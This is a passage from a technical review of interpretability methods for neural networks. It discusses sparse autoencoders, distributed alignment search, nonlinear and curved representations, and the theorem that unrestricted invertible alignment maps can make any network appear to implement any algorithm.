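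Finding the right weights is difficult, however. In the three-feature example, a one-layer encoder that measures each direction and applies a ReLU gives features 1 and 2 values of 0.5 when both should be 1. Using that state as a source would transfer only half of feature 1. A slower procedure that searches for the sparsest combination of non-negative weights would recover 1, 1 and 0 exactly. Shi and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, such procedures need a width that grows only in proportion to $k$, apart from a logarithmic factor. An ordinary ReLU sparse autoencoder uses the simpler, one-layer kind of encoder.

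The directions are uncertain too. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a dictionary can approximate the activations well without uniquely determining which of its features are active. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries trained on a model of astronomical data. All of them steered the model better than random directions of the same strength, but the differences between training runs with different random seeds were larger than the effect under test. How accurately a dictionary rebuilt the activations also did not predict how well it would steer. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

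Another option is to reduce the overlap between feature directions. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) proved a bound on the unwanted effects of changing one feature. The bound shrinks as the squared overlaps between directions shrink. They then added a penalty on overlap to a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features in the middle of the language model Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model with the autoencoder in place.

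In one example, a word problem asked how many pages Mike writes in a year. Replacing the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" made the model write about Aquaman while still reaching the right answer, 624. Miller and colleagues report that a stronger penalty on overlap between features made the effects of such replacements more isolated, with no significant loss of accuracy on school mathematics. Overlap was highest without the penalty, so there was no sign that the features tend towards right angles without it. Because the fine-tuning changed the model, the method shows how to build a network that is easier to edit but gives less evidence about how the original network stored its variables.

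For a researcher looking for a specific variable, the main argument for orthogonal subspaces is that DAS performed better in RAVEL and MIB. Swapping values in a subspace also requires only a projection, without estimating how active each feature is.

### Finding orthogonal subspaces without labels

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) combines parts of both approaches. Its method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), learns a rotation and divides the new coordinates into orthogonal subspaces, as DAS does, but it uses only recorded activations and doesn't need an algorithm specified in advance. NDM assumes that features often come in groups in which only one can be active at a time. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a". Features in the same group can overlap within one subspace, while different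 groups occupy orthogonal subspaces.

The hand game and the coin show why distances between neighbours can reveal the groups. Let the strength of each feature vary from input to input. If we project the hidden states onto the plane for the hand game, they all fall on three lines from the origin, so each point has a close neighbour. If we choose a plane that mixes the hand game with the coin, the points spread out over the plane and the neighbours are further away. NDM therefore looks for the rotation $R$ that minimises

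$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lVert (Rh_n)^{(s)} - (Rh_{n^*})^{(s)}\big\rVert$$

Here $(Rh_n)^{(s)}$ is the part of hidden state $n$ in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour in that subspace. Huang and Hahn also give a looser justification that does not depend on exclusive groups. Short distances between nearest neighbours indicate low entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Rotating the hidden state does not change its total entropy, so lowering the entropy of the parts in separate subspaces makes them less dependent on one another.

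To set the sizes of its subspaces, NDM starts with many small ones, regularly estimates how much information each pair shares, and merges pairs that share more than a chosen threshold. In a toy network with 12 dimensions and two exclusive groups of 20 features, NDM found two six-dimensional subspaces that matched the groups almost perfectly.

Huang and Hahn ran a test on a real model, GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 768 dimensions. Earlier researchers had worked out how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and how it chooses a later year to end a sentence about a war that began in 1732. Huang and Hahn therefore knew which information to change and in which layer. They swapped one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It is 0 if all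 subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all the effect. Because a large subspace could score well by holding everything, they also divided each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions.

The table compares NDM with subspaces made by clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder.

| Information changed | Layer | NDM | Clustered features | NDM, per dimension | Clustered features, per dimension |
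|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Position of the repeated name | 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Position of the repeated name | 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| The repeated name | 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Last two digits of the starting year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

NDM averaged 0.71 across these scores and a third version that adjusts for variance, compared with 0.56 for the clustered features and 0.21 for a random rotation. In the test with years, swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by about 30 percentage points, and no other subspace lowered it by more than about 5. However, the clustered features did better than NDM on the unadjusted effects in layer 8, so NDM's advantage there depends on adjusting for size.

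The average is also somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings by their scores on these same tests. Scores across the settings ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, although all but two were above 0.56. A more basic limitation is that the Gini coefficient measures concentration, not agreement with an algorithm. One subspace could have nearly all the effect for a name and also hold other information that the test never changed.

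Huang and Hahn found similar signs of separation in larger models. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text that falsely said Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked for his field. The model normally repeated the text about 60 per cent of the time. This rose to 100 per cent when they replaced the activations in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person, about whom the model had no stored knowledge. Replacing them with activations from a prompt that disrupted only the false statement did not make the model use its stored knowledge more often. Another subspace showed the opposite pattern.

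NDM is most useful when a researcher does not yet know which variables to look for, because it can find candidate subspaces to test with interchange interventions. It is less suited to separating variables that tend to vary together. Huang and Hahn expect it to merge a city's country with its continent, for example, because each gives so much information about the other. Variables in an algorithm are often related like this, since each is computed from its parents. With DAS, a researcher can try to separate them by using pairs of inputs in which only one variable changes. NDM's subspaces in GPT-2 also had at least 32 dimensions, so a yes/no variable that needs only one or two would probably share its subspace with something else.

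## What if the network does not store the variable linearly?

DAS and NDM both search for linear subspaces of the hidden state. If a network stores a variable in some other form, neither method can isolate it, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network lacks the variable. Researchers usually accept this risk because of the linear representation hypothesis, which Sutter and colleagues formulate as the claim that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their hidden states.

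Other researchers use the same name for different claims, and evidence against one claim may leave another untouched:

- Each feature has one direction, and the hidden state's coordinate along it gives the feature's value. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describe this as half of the hypothesis in its traditional form.
- Each feature has one subspace, which may be a plane or something larger.
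- Features combine by addition. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) presents the hypothesis this way, with the hidden state as a weighted sum of feature vectors.

Any of these claims could cover all features or only some. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) accept that networks encode some concepts linearly but dispute the stronger claim that networks learn only linear encodings.

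DAS can give a variable several dimensions, but it requires different variables' subspaces to be at right angles, which is not part of the hypothesis. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) mentions both rotations and the larger class of invertible linear maps as alignment maps that fit the hypothesis. A search over rotations can therefore fail even when the hypothesis is true.

### Why expect linear storage?

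The best theoretical reason to expect linear storage is the way a layer reads the hidden state. Each neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of the activations, which measures the hidden state along one direction, and then applies a nonlinear function. Lecture slides by Işık (2026), *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, give the example of a neuron that tests for "Michael Jordan". If the test succeeds, a second matrix adds the direction for "plays basketball" to the hidden state. The next layer can therefore use a variable with its own direction in one step, whereas a more complicated code would take extra neurons or layers to unpack.

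Each layer of a language model adds its output to the existing hidden state, so it can write new information along one direction without changing what earlier layers wrote along others.

Experiments also provide plenty of evidence for linear representations. Engels and colleagues list studies that found one-dimensional representations of whether a statement is true, positions on an Othello board, and quantities such as latitude and birth year. Researchers can often steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its hidden state.

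None of this establishes the strong version. A single neuron responds to only one direction, but the thousands of neurons in a layer can together compute a curved function of the hidden state. Sutter and colleagues point out that networks are nonlinear functions, so there is no reason to assume in advance that they store everything linearly. Successful linear probes are also a biased sample, because they find only variables that can be decoded linearly. Steering with a fixed vector often has unwanted effects, such as less fluent text.

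### Circles and helices

The months of the year are a natural candidate for a feature that needs more than one direction. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, but a circle doesn't because its coordinates constrain each other. For example, at the rightmost point, the height must be zero.

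To find irreducible features, they grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and scored each group for irreducibility. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles and ranked between 9th and 28th out of 1,000. Few of the other high-ranking groups were easy to interpret, so it is unclear how common irreducible features are.

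The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers fitted a plane in which the starting days or months lay on a circle, replaced the original point with the one for a different day or month, and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole hidden state. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the angle determined which day the model used. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

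A variable stored on a circle does not fit the one-direction claim, but DAS can handle it with little difficulty. Suppose January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0), with the other months evenly spaced around the circle. The base has January and the source has April. Swapping the whole plane gives (0, 1), which is April. Swapping only the first coordinate gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every month. Swapping only the second gives (1, 1), whose angle falls between February and March. A tilted axis could get this pair right, but no single axis works for every pair, so DAS needs two dimensions, as it does with rock, paper and scissors. Engels and colleagues regard their circles as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

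The same is true of a more elaborate shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted to the hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99. They modelled the hidden state for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right)^{\!\top}$$

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry grows steadily while the others go round in circles, which makes the shape a kind of helix. It is a curved function of $a$, but $C$ has only nine columns, so every number lies in the same nine-dimensional subspace. (Eight dimensions are enough for whole numbers, because the sine with period 2 is then always zero.)

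To test the fit, they ran the language model GPT-J on one sum, replaced the hidden state for its first number with the fitted state for another number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The score rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the real hidden state, and 6.13 with the hidden state's first nine principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. On three other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, so the model probably stores more about a number than the helix contains. A DAS search needs only a subspace large enough to contain the shape, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the shape correctly, but the search doesn't reveal it either.

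Engels and colleagues noticed that the radius of their circles varies with the "intensity" of the representation. If an algorithm had one variable for the day and another for the intensity, swapping the circle's plane would transfer both. A rotation could not separate them, because that requires coordinates for the angle and the distance from the centre, which no rotation provides.

### Storing position as size

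Csordás and colleagues found networks where the problem is more serious. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single hidden state after each. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. When the repeating starts, the hidden state is the network's only record of the input, so it must contain every token. Networks with 48 neurons repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly, those with 64 repeated 97 per cent, and larger ones made almost no mistakes.

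The obvious algorithm has one variable for each position, which holds the token at that position. Csordás and colleagues looked for these variables with a version of DAS that learns both a rotation and which of the new coordinates belong to each position. When that failed on the smaller networks, they tried variables for pairs of adjacent tokens. The table gives the share of interventions after which the whole output sequence was correct.

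| Neurons | Linear, one token per variable | Linear, two tokens per variable | "Onion" intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The explanation came from the GRU's gates, which control how much of each new input enters the hidden state. In the largest network, different gates shut sharply at different positions, leaving each token in its own part of the hidden state. In the 64-neuron network, all the gates closed gradually and in unison, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before, and that scale recorded its position.

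A toy version with two neurons shows how this works. Let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and let each token enter at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. The sequence A, B, A gives

$$(1, 0) + 0.4\,(0, 1) + 0.16\,(1, 0) = (1.16,\ 0.4)$$

The larger entry belongs to A, so the network outputs A. It then receives its own output as input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.16, 0.4). B's entry is now larger, so the network outputs B and subtracts 0.4 times B. That leaves (0.16, 0), so the last token is A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

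No fixed subspace holds the second token here. The first neuron's activation is 1 if the first token is A, plus 0.4 if the second is A, plus 0.16 if the third is A, so any direction that varies with one token also varies with the others. Swapping the whole hidden state transfers all three tokens. To change only the second token from B to A, an experimenter has to add 0.4 × (A − B), or (0.4, −0.4). The result is (1.56, 0), which the network would repeat as A, A, A.

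The onion intervention on the real GRUs has the same form:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

Here $E$ is a learned vector for each token, $s_j$ is the scale for position $j$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, so different neurons can have different scales. Gradient descent learns $E$, $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ while the GRU stays frozen. Fixing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which stops the search from learning how the scale changes with position, reduced accuracy to 21 per cent.

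The hidden state is still a sum of contributions, one for each token, so the claim about addition holds. The claim about subspaces fails because the contributions from different positions point in the same directions.

The success of the onion intervention does not prove that a network stores position as size, because the intervention also works on the 1,024-neuron network, where each token has its own subspace. It also has an advantage over an ordinary swap, since the experimenter supplies the token already at the position. The case for the small networks rests on several results together, including the pattern of the gates, the failure of the linear interventions, and probes on the 64-neuron network. A linear probe recovered 1 per cent of sequences, a nonlinear probe that predicted all the tokens at once recovered 4 per cent, and a probe that peeled off the tokens in order recovered 97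 per cent.

Csordás and colleagues also checked whether their version of DAS can work in a network this small. They trained GRUs that don't receive their own output while repeating, and so cannot peel. The linear intervention on pairs of tokens scored 95 per cent in these GRUs with 64 neurons but only 18 per cent with 48, so the check doesn't cover the smallest size.

It is unclear how far this finding extends. A network that gave each of 30 tokens a separate direction at each of nine positions would need 270 directions in a 64-dimensional space, while an onion needs only 30. Networks with more dimensions mostly used subspaces. An onion also suits tasks that use tokens in a fixed order, but it would be a poor way to store facts that the network must look up in any order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models face a similar pressure to compress because these models represent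 so many features, but their experiments covered only GRUs.

### Moving along a curve

More recent work on language models has focused on curved shapes within a subspace, often called manifolds. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an experimenter moves the hidden state along such a curve instead of in a straight line.

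Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition problems involving weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the hidden states in layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages within a 64-dimensional subspace. They moved the hidden state from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. In the weekday problems, the model's preferred answer passed through the days in order along the curve. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days and sometimes went to unrelated words.

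They measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without any intervention. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight path; for ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49. They also searched for hidden states that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line in all four tasks, though the resemblance was weaker for ages.

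This is good evidence against steering in straight lines, but weaker evidence against DAS. The straight and curved paths have the same endpoints, and the straight path causes problems between them. A DAS swap skips the points in between, so if the subspace contains the whole curve, the swapped value is also on the curve. The risk of leaving the curve is greater when the subspace contains only part of it, or when a method blends the base's value with the source's, as Boundless DAS does during training.

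Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the right units for causal analysis are positions along such curves. Fitting the curves to naturally occurring activations would also limit how far a researcher could adjust the mapping to fit a preferred algorithm. The proposal is promising, but all their interventions changed the answer itself. They leave the relevant test, on intermediate variables, to future work. They also knew the order of the days and months in advance and used it to fit the curves, which a researcher studying an unfamiliar variable couldn't do.

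Curved features are a bigger problem when you examine sparse autoencoder features one at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) models the hidden state as a sum of points, each from a curved shape in its own small subspace. If every shape is a ray from the origin, this reduces to the one-direction version of the hypothesis. An autoencoder could represent a curved shape compactly, with a small group of features that span its subspace and are active together for every value. It could also use different features for different stretches of the curve.

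Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two. The autoencoders used many more features to reconstruct a shape than its subspace had dimensions. When the variable was the calendar year, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone looking for a single "year" feature would find only these partial ones and might conclude that the model has no such variable.

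Researchers can sometimes reassemble the fragments by studying which features tend to be active together or exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues used this approach to recover groups for temperature, colour and political bias, along with one they had not been looking for, which tracked uncertainty in scientific measurements. They describe this regrouping as a workaround, since many features respond to a mixture of things. They are also cautious about the word "manifold", which they call "partly convention" and "partly hope".

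### How much does a low score prove?

A variable can seem absent because the search used the wrong site, too few dimensions, or only rotations. In the 64-neuron GRU, the linear interventions scored 0 and 1 per cent, yet the hidden state must have held every token, because the network went on to repeat nearly all the sequences from it. A nonlinear probe also failed there, so a variable may be present even when both methods fail to find it.

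The easiest response to a low score is to allow more dimensions, which would be enough for a circle or a helix. Another test is to swap the entire hidden state, which transfers whatever the site holds, in any form. If the full swap doesn't change the output, the site probably doesn't matter for the task, unless the network keeps a second copy elsewhere. If it does change the output but no smaller subspace works, the site may store the variable in a form that a rotation can't separate, or the proposed algorithm may be wrong. A negative result is more convincing if the same search succeeds on a similar network that does store its variables linearly, as in the control Csordás and colleagues ran.

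Letting the alignment map be any invertible function would avoid false negatives, but a high score would then be no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can match any network to any algorithm. Csordás and colleagues instead studied the gates, worked out a specific nonlinear code that would explain them, and built an intervention that could express little besides that code.

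## What happens when the mapping may be any invertible function?

The definition of a distributed abstraction lets each layer's alignment map be a rotation or any other rule that pairs hidden states with new coordinates one to one, however irregular. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, a perfect alignment map exists for any network that solves a task and any algorithm that gives the task's right answers. With that map, every interchange intervention on the network matches the algorithm, so IIA is 100 per cent.

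For hierarchical equality, the same network would match the natural algorithm, the algorithm that computes only *Left*, and the one that carries the first object forward. Swaps normally distinguish these algorithms, but an unrestricted map allows a different definition of a swap for each one.

### The five assumptions

1. The inputs are countable, which means that someone could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. Texts and images of a fixed size qualify. The inputs to hierarchical equality are lists of real numbers, which strictly do not qualify, although a computer can store only finitely many of them.
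2. Different inputs never produce the same hidden state in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability one for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when their weights are random and their arithmetic is exact. ReLU can break the assumption in other networks by turning different negative activations into 0. As a check, the researchers ran 1.28 million inputs through a hierarchical equality network, with ten random seeds, and found no two that shared a hidden state.
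3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some hidden state must make the later layers rank that answer strictly first, but it need not be a state that any input produces.
4. The network has enough room, in the right order. Each variable needs a coordinate of its own, in a later layer than its parents, and every layer needs at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

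The second assumption has a consequence that is easy to miss. If no two inputs share a hidden state, a late layer still contains a trace of everything about the input, even if it has finished computing the answer. An unrestricted map can use this trace even when it is far too faint for the later layers to use.

### How the proof builds the map

The proof works through the network one layer at a time. In a layer with none of the algorithm's variables, the map leaves the hidden state unchanged. In a layer with at least one, the construction has five steps:

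1. Give every hidden state that can occur a new list of coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate identifies the whole state by itself, like a serial number. There are enough serial numbers because the hidden states are countable and the real numbers are not.
2. Read a variable by looking it up. The serial number identifies the hidden state, which identifies the input and any swaps in earlier layers, and these determine the variable's value.
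3. Make a swap. The variable's coordinate now has the source's serial number, while the spare coordinate still has the base's. No ordinary run produces mismatched serial numbers, so the map is still free to decide which hidden state they stand for.
4. Run the algorithm. The two serial numbers identify both inputs, so they contain everything needed to work out what the algorithm outputs after this swap.
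5. Assign the mismatched coordinates to an unused hidden state from which the later layers give that output. The third assumption guarantees one such state. Slightly different states give the same output, so there are uncountably many, and only countably many swaps need one. Each swap can therefore have its own state, which keeps the map invertible.

The proof then extends the map to the rest of the space and moves on to the next layer, where it also assigns serial numbers to the states created by earlier swaps. The construction does not require similar hidden states to have similar coordinates.

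The fifth assumption is that the network already gives the right answer without a swap. This is the one case the map cannot affect, because the map and its inverse then cancel out and the network gives its usual answer.

### A lookup table that does the algorithm's work

A small network shows how empty such a match can be. Its task is "*p* and *q*", with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden neurons:

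$$H_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1), \qquad H_2 = 1 + 2p + q$$

The first neuron, $H_1$, already contains the answer, since it is 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 otherwise. The output is true if $H_1$ is above 0.5. The second neuron is 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), respectively, but it does not affect the output.

Suppose a researcher claims that this layer holds *p* as a separate variable and that the network combines it with *q* afterwards. Nothing after this layer combines variables, so the claim describes the network poorly, but an invertible map can still make the claim pass every test.

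The map gives input number $n$ the coordinates $(n, n)$. The first coordinate encodes *p*, which is true when that coordinate is 3 or 4, and the second is spare. After a swap, the coordinates are $(s, b)$, where $s$ is the source's number and $b$ is the base's. If $s$ and $b$ differ, the map returns a hidden state whose first neuron is the algorithm's answer, using *p* from the source and *q* from the base. The second neuron is $10s + b$, which makes the hidden state unique. The table shows five of the sixteen swaps.

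| Base | Source | Coordinates after swap | Hidden state returned | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | (1, 32) | true | true |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 12) | false | false |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 4) | (0, 24) | false | false |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | (0, 13) | false | false |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (1, 4) | true | true |

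All sixteen swaps match, so IIA is 100 per cent. But the person who filled in the table worked out "*p* and *q*" for each mismatched pair, while the network only checked whether the first neuron was above 0.5.

The same network can match an odder algorithm just as well. This algorithm has a variable that is true if *p* = *q*, and it outputs true if both that variable and *p* are true. It also gives the right answer on all four inputs. With base (1, 0) and source (0, 0), it outputs true after the swap, while the first algorithm outputs false. The map can match this output by returning (1, 13) instead of (0, 13). Changing six of the twelve mismatched entries in this way gives the second algorithm a perfect score.

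No rotation could do the same here. In the first row of the table, the base and source have hidden states (0, 2) and (0, 3), which differ by one unit in the second neuron. Swapping the coordinate along any single axis raises the first neuron by at most 0.5, which is not enough to make the output true.

### Maps that gradient descent can learn

The theorem says only that a suitable map exists. To see whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues repeated the search for variables with three kinds of map. The first was the identity, which leaves the neurons as they are, and the search chose neurons for each variable one at a time. The second was an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The third was a reversible neural network, which splits the hidden state into halves $a$ and $b$ and computes

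$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a')$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. Anyone who has $a'$ and $b'$ can subtract $G(a')$ to recover $b$, then subtract $F(b)$ to recover $a$. The map is therefore invertible whatever $F$ and $G$ compute, and stacking more such layers makes it more flexible.

On hierarchical equality, the identity map generally did worst. Orthogonal maps reproduced the pattern from 2023, in which the natural algorithm's variables are easy to find in the first layer and much harder in the third. But a ten-layer reversible network achieved nearly perfect IIA in every layer of the analyzed model, both for the natural algorithm and for the one with only *Left*.

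The natural explanation of the 2023 pattern is that the network has merged the two relations by the third layer. This may still be right, but it assumes that a variable counts as present only if a rotation can isolate it, because the more flexible map isolated "*Left*" in the third layer of the same kind of network.

A second task gives stronger evidence, because the researchers knew which algorithm each network followed. The input is three pairs of objects. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be true if the first, second and third pairs match, respectively. The correct output is "(*A* and *B*) or (*B* and *C*)", which is equivalent to "*B* and (*A* or *C*)". The first algorithm has the variables "*A* and *B*" and "*B* and *C*", and the second has the variables *B* and "*A* or *C*". Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make one network hold the first algorithm's variables in its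 second layer and another network hold the second algorithm's.

With orthogonal maps, each network scored perfectly in that layer for the algorithm it was trained on. The network trained on the first algorithm scored only about 0.75 for the second, and the network trained on the second scored about 0.65 for the first. With reversible maps, the gap almost vanished for the first network, and the second network scored perfectly for both algorithms. The scores could therefore no longer be used to identify which algorithm each network had been trained on.

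### Networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tried untrained networks, whose weights are random. Such a network has not learned any algorithm for the task, so a good test should give it a low score. On hierarchical equality, where guessing gives about 50 per cent, the most flexible maps reached more than 80 per cent in the first layer of an untrained network.

The result was more extreme in language models. The researchers tested Pythia, a family of models released with copies saved at many points during training, on indirect object identification. In this task, a model completes sentences like the earlier one where John gives Mary a drink. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

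Of the four model sizes tested, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But a reversible map in the middle layer gave perfect IIA in the untrained versions of all four. In the two smallest models, IIA was lower after training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the hidden states of small models point in increasingly similar directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

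They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to get the task right at around step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map had nearly perfect IIA at every saved step, including the one before training began. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. The IIA of orthogonal maps followed the model's accuracy much more closely and came near 100 per cent only at the end.

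These results go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. They are possible because IIA, as measured here, counts only runs with a swap. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel, so an untrained model does no better at the task. When the base and source differ, the swap creates a combination of coordinates that neither input produces, and training the map can change which activations that combination becomes. A model can therefore score 100 per cent on swaps while failing the task.

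Rotations are much more limited, but they do not rule this out. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on random networks when they introduced the method in 2023. It failed on small ones, but its scores rose as the hidden layer grew. One plausible reason is that a wider layer contains more random directions, so a search is more likely to find some that happen to have the desired effect. The failure on small networks is reassuring about the original hierarchical equality result, which came from a layer of 16 neurons, but less so about results from language models, whose hidden states have thousands of dimensions.

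### Where the learned maps failed

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map in their proof is an extreme form of overfitting. Building it requires knowing exactly which hidden states can occur and how the later layers respond to each possible replacement. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent can learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others.

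For the algorithm that carries the first object forward, IIA on hierarchical equality stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, including the reversible one. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a perfect map should exist, so the researchers investigated why training hadn't found one. With the usual 1.28 million training pairs, the reversible network could not get above 55 per cent even on the pairs it was trained on. With only 1,000 pairs, it could memorise them and got more than 99 per cent right, but it lacked the capacity to memorise the larger set.

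The distances between hidden states suggest why the table was so hard to learn. In a sample of inputs, the researchers measured the smallest distance between two inputs with the same values of *Left* and *Right*, and between two with different values. Before the network processed the inputs, the second distance was about twice the first. By the third layer, it was about 45 times the first (0.015 compared with 0.00033). Training had squeezed together the hidden states of inputs that differ only in their particular objects, so a map that must recover which object came first has to separate nearly identical states. The relations are easier to recover because the network keeps states with different relation values further apart.

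So the size of a reversible map limits which algorithms it can fit, and the limit depends partly on how the network organises its hidden states. A low score from a map of moderate size may therefore be some evidence about the network. It is hard to say how much, because training the map can also fail for mundane reasons. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the language experiment on five separately trained versions of the 410-million-parameter model, they could not align one version that had learned the task, and suspected they had not tuned the map's training well enough. On the smallest untrained model, the map's loss stayed flat for thousands of steps and then suddenly dropped, so a researcher who stopped early would have found no alignment.

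The most informative failure came when the map was tested on new names. In the main language experiment, the training and test sets had no sentences in common, but they used the same names. The researchers then trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, again using the 410-million-parameter model. Even the flexible map now failed on the untrained model, but it still had perfect IIA on the trained model, where the orthogonal map also did reasonably well.

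Sutter and colleagues' main text describes this as a failure to generalise to new names, but their appendix shows that the failure occurred only with the untrained model. This makes the result more useful, because the stricter test distinguished a model that can do the task from one that can't, while both scored perfectly on the original test. It suggests that the map for the untrained model had learned facts about particular names, whereas the map for the trained model could use something more general in that model.

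Success on new inputs is still not enough to identify an algorithm. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, each test input consisted of newly drawn random numbers that had not been used to train the maps, but the flexible maps worked for the wrong algorithm as well as the right one. New names were a harder test for the untrained language model than new random numbers were for these networks. Sutter and colleagues leave open why some of their maps generalise so well.

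### The dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a variable that the network uses, as happened with the small GRUs that store a token's position as its scale. Allowing any invertible map prevents such misses, but the researcher then learns little from finding a map that works. Maps of intermediate complexity are also possible, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify how complex they should be.

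Researchers faced the same choice with probes, since a sufficiently powerful classifier can learn a variable that the network never computes. The theorem shows that the advantage of interventions, which seemed to avoid this problem, depends on restricting the map. A powerful enough map can itself compute the effect of the intervention, as the lookup table did.

The dilemma also makes it difficult to find out how networks store variables. Researchers who use only linear maps assume from the start that storage is linear. They could instead compare the scores of different kinds of map. In the 410-million-parameter model, the orthogonal map's score rose as the model learned the task, which seems to favour linear storage. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the orthogonal map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy,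 so the map may have been learning part of the task too.

They advise deciding case by case. A researcher who has reason to think the relevant variables are stored linearly can restrict the map to linear functions. Without such a reason, the researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed rule for how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

### Does every network implement every algorithm?

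The theorem revives a philosophical dispute about what it means for a physical system to run a program. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if any mapping from physical states to a program's states is allowed, the claim that a system runs a program becomes trivial. A common response was to require that the mapping preserve causes and effects, including what would happen if someone changed part of the system.

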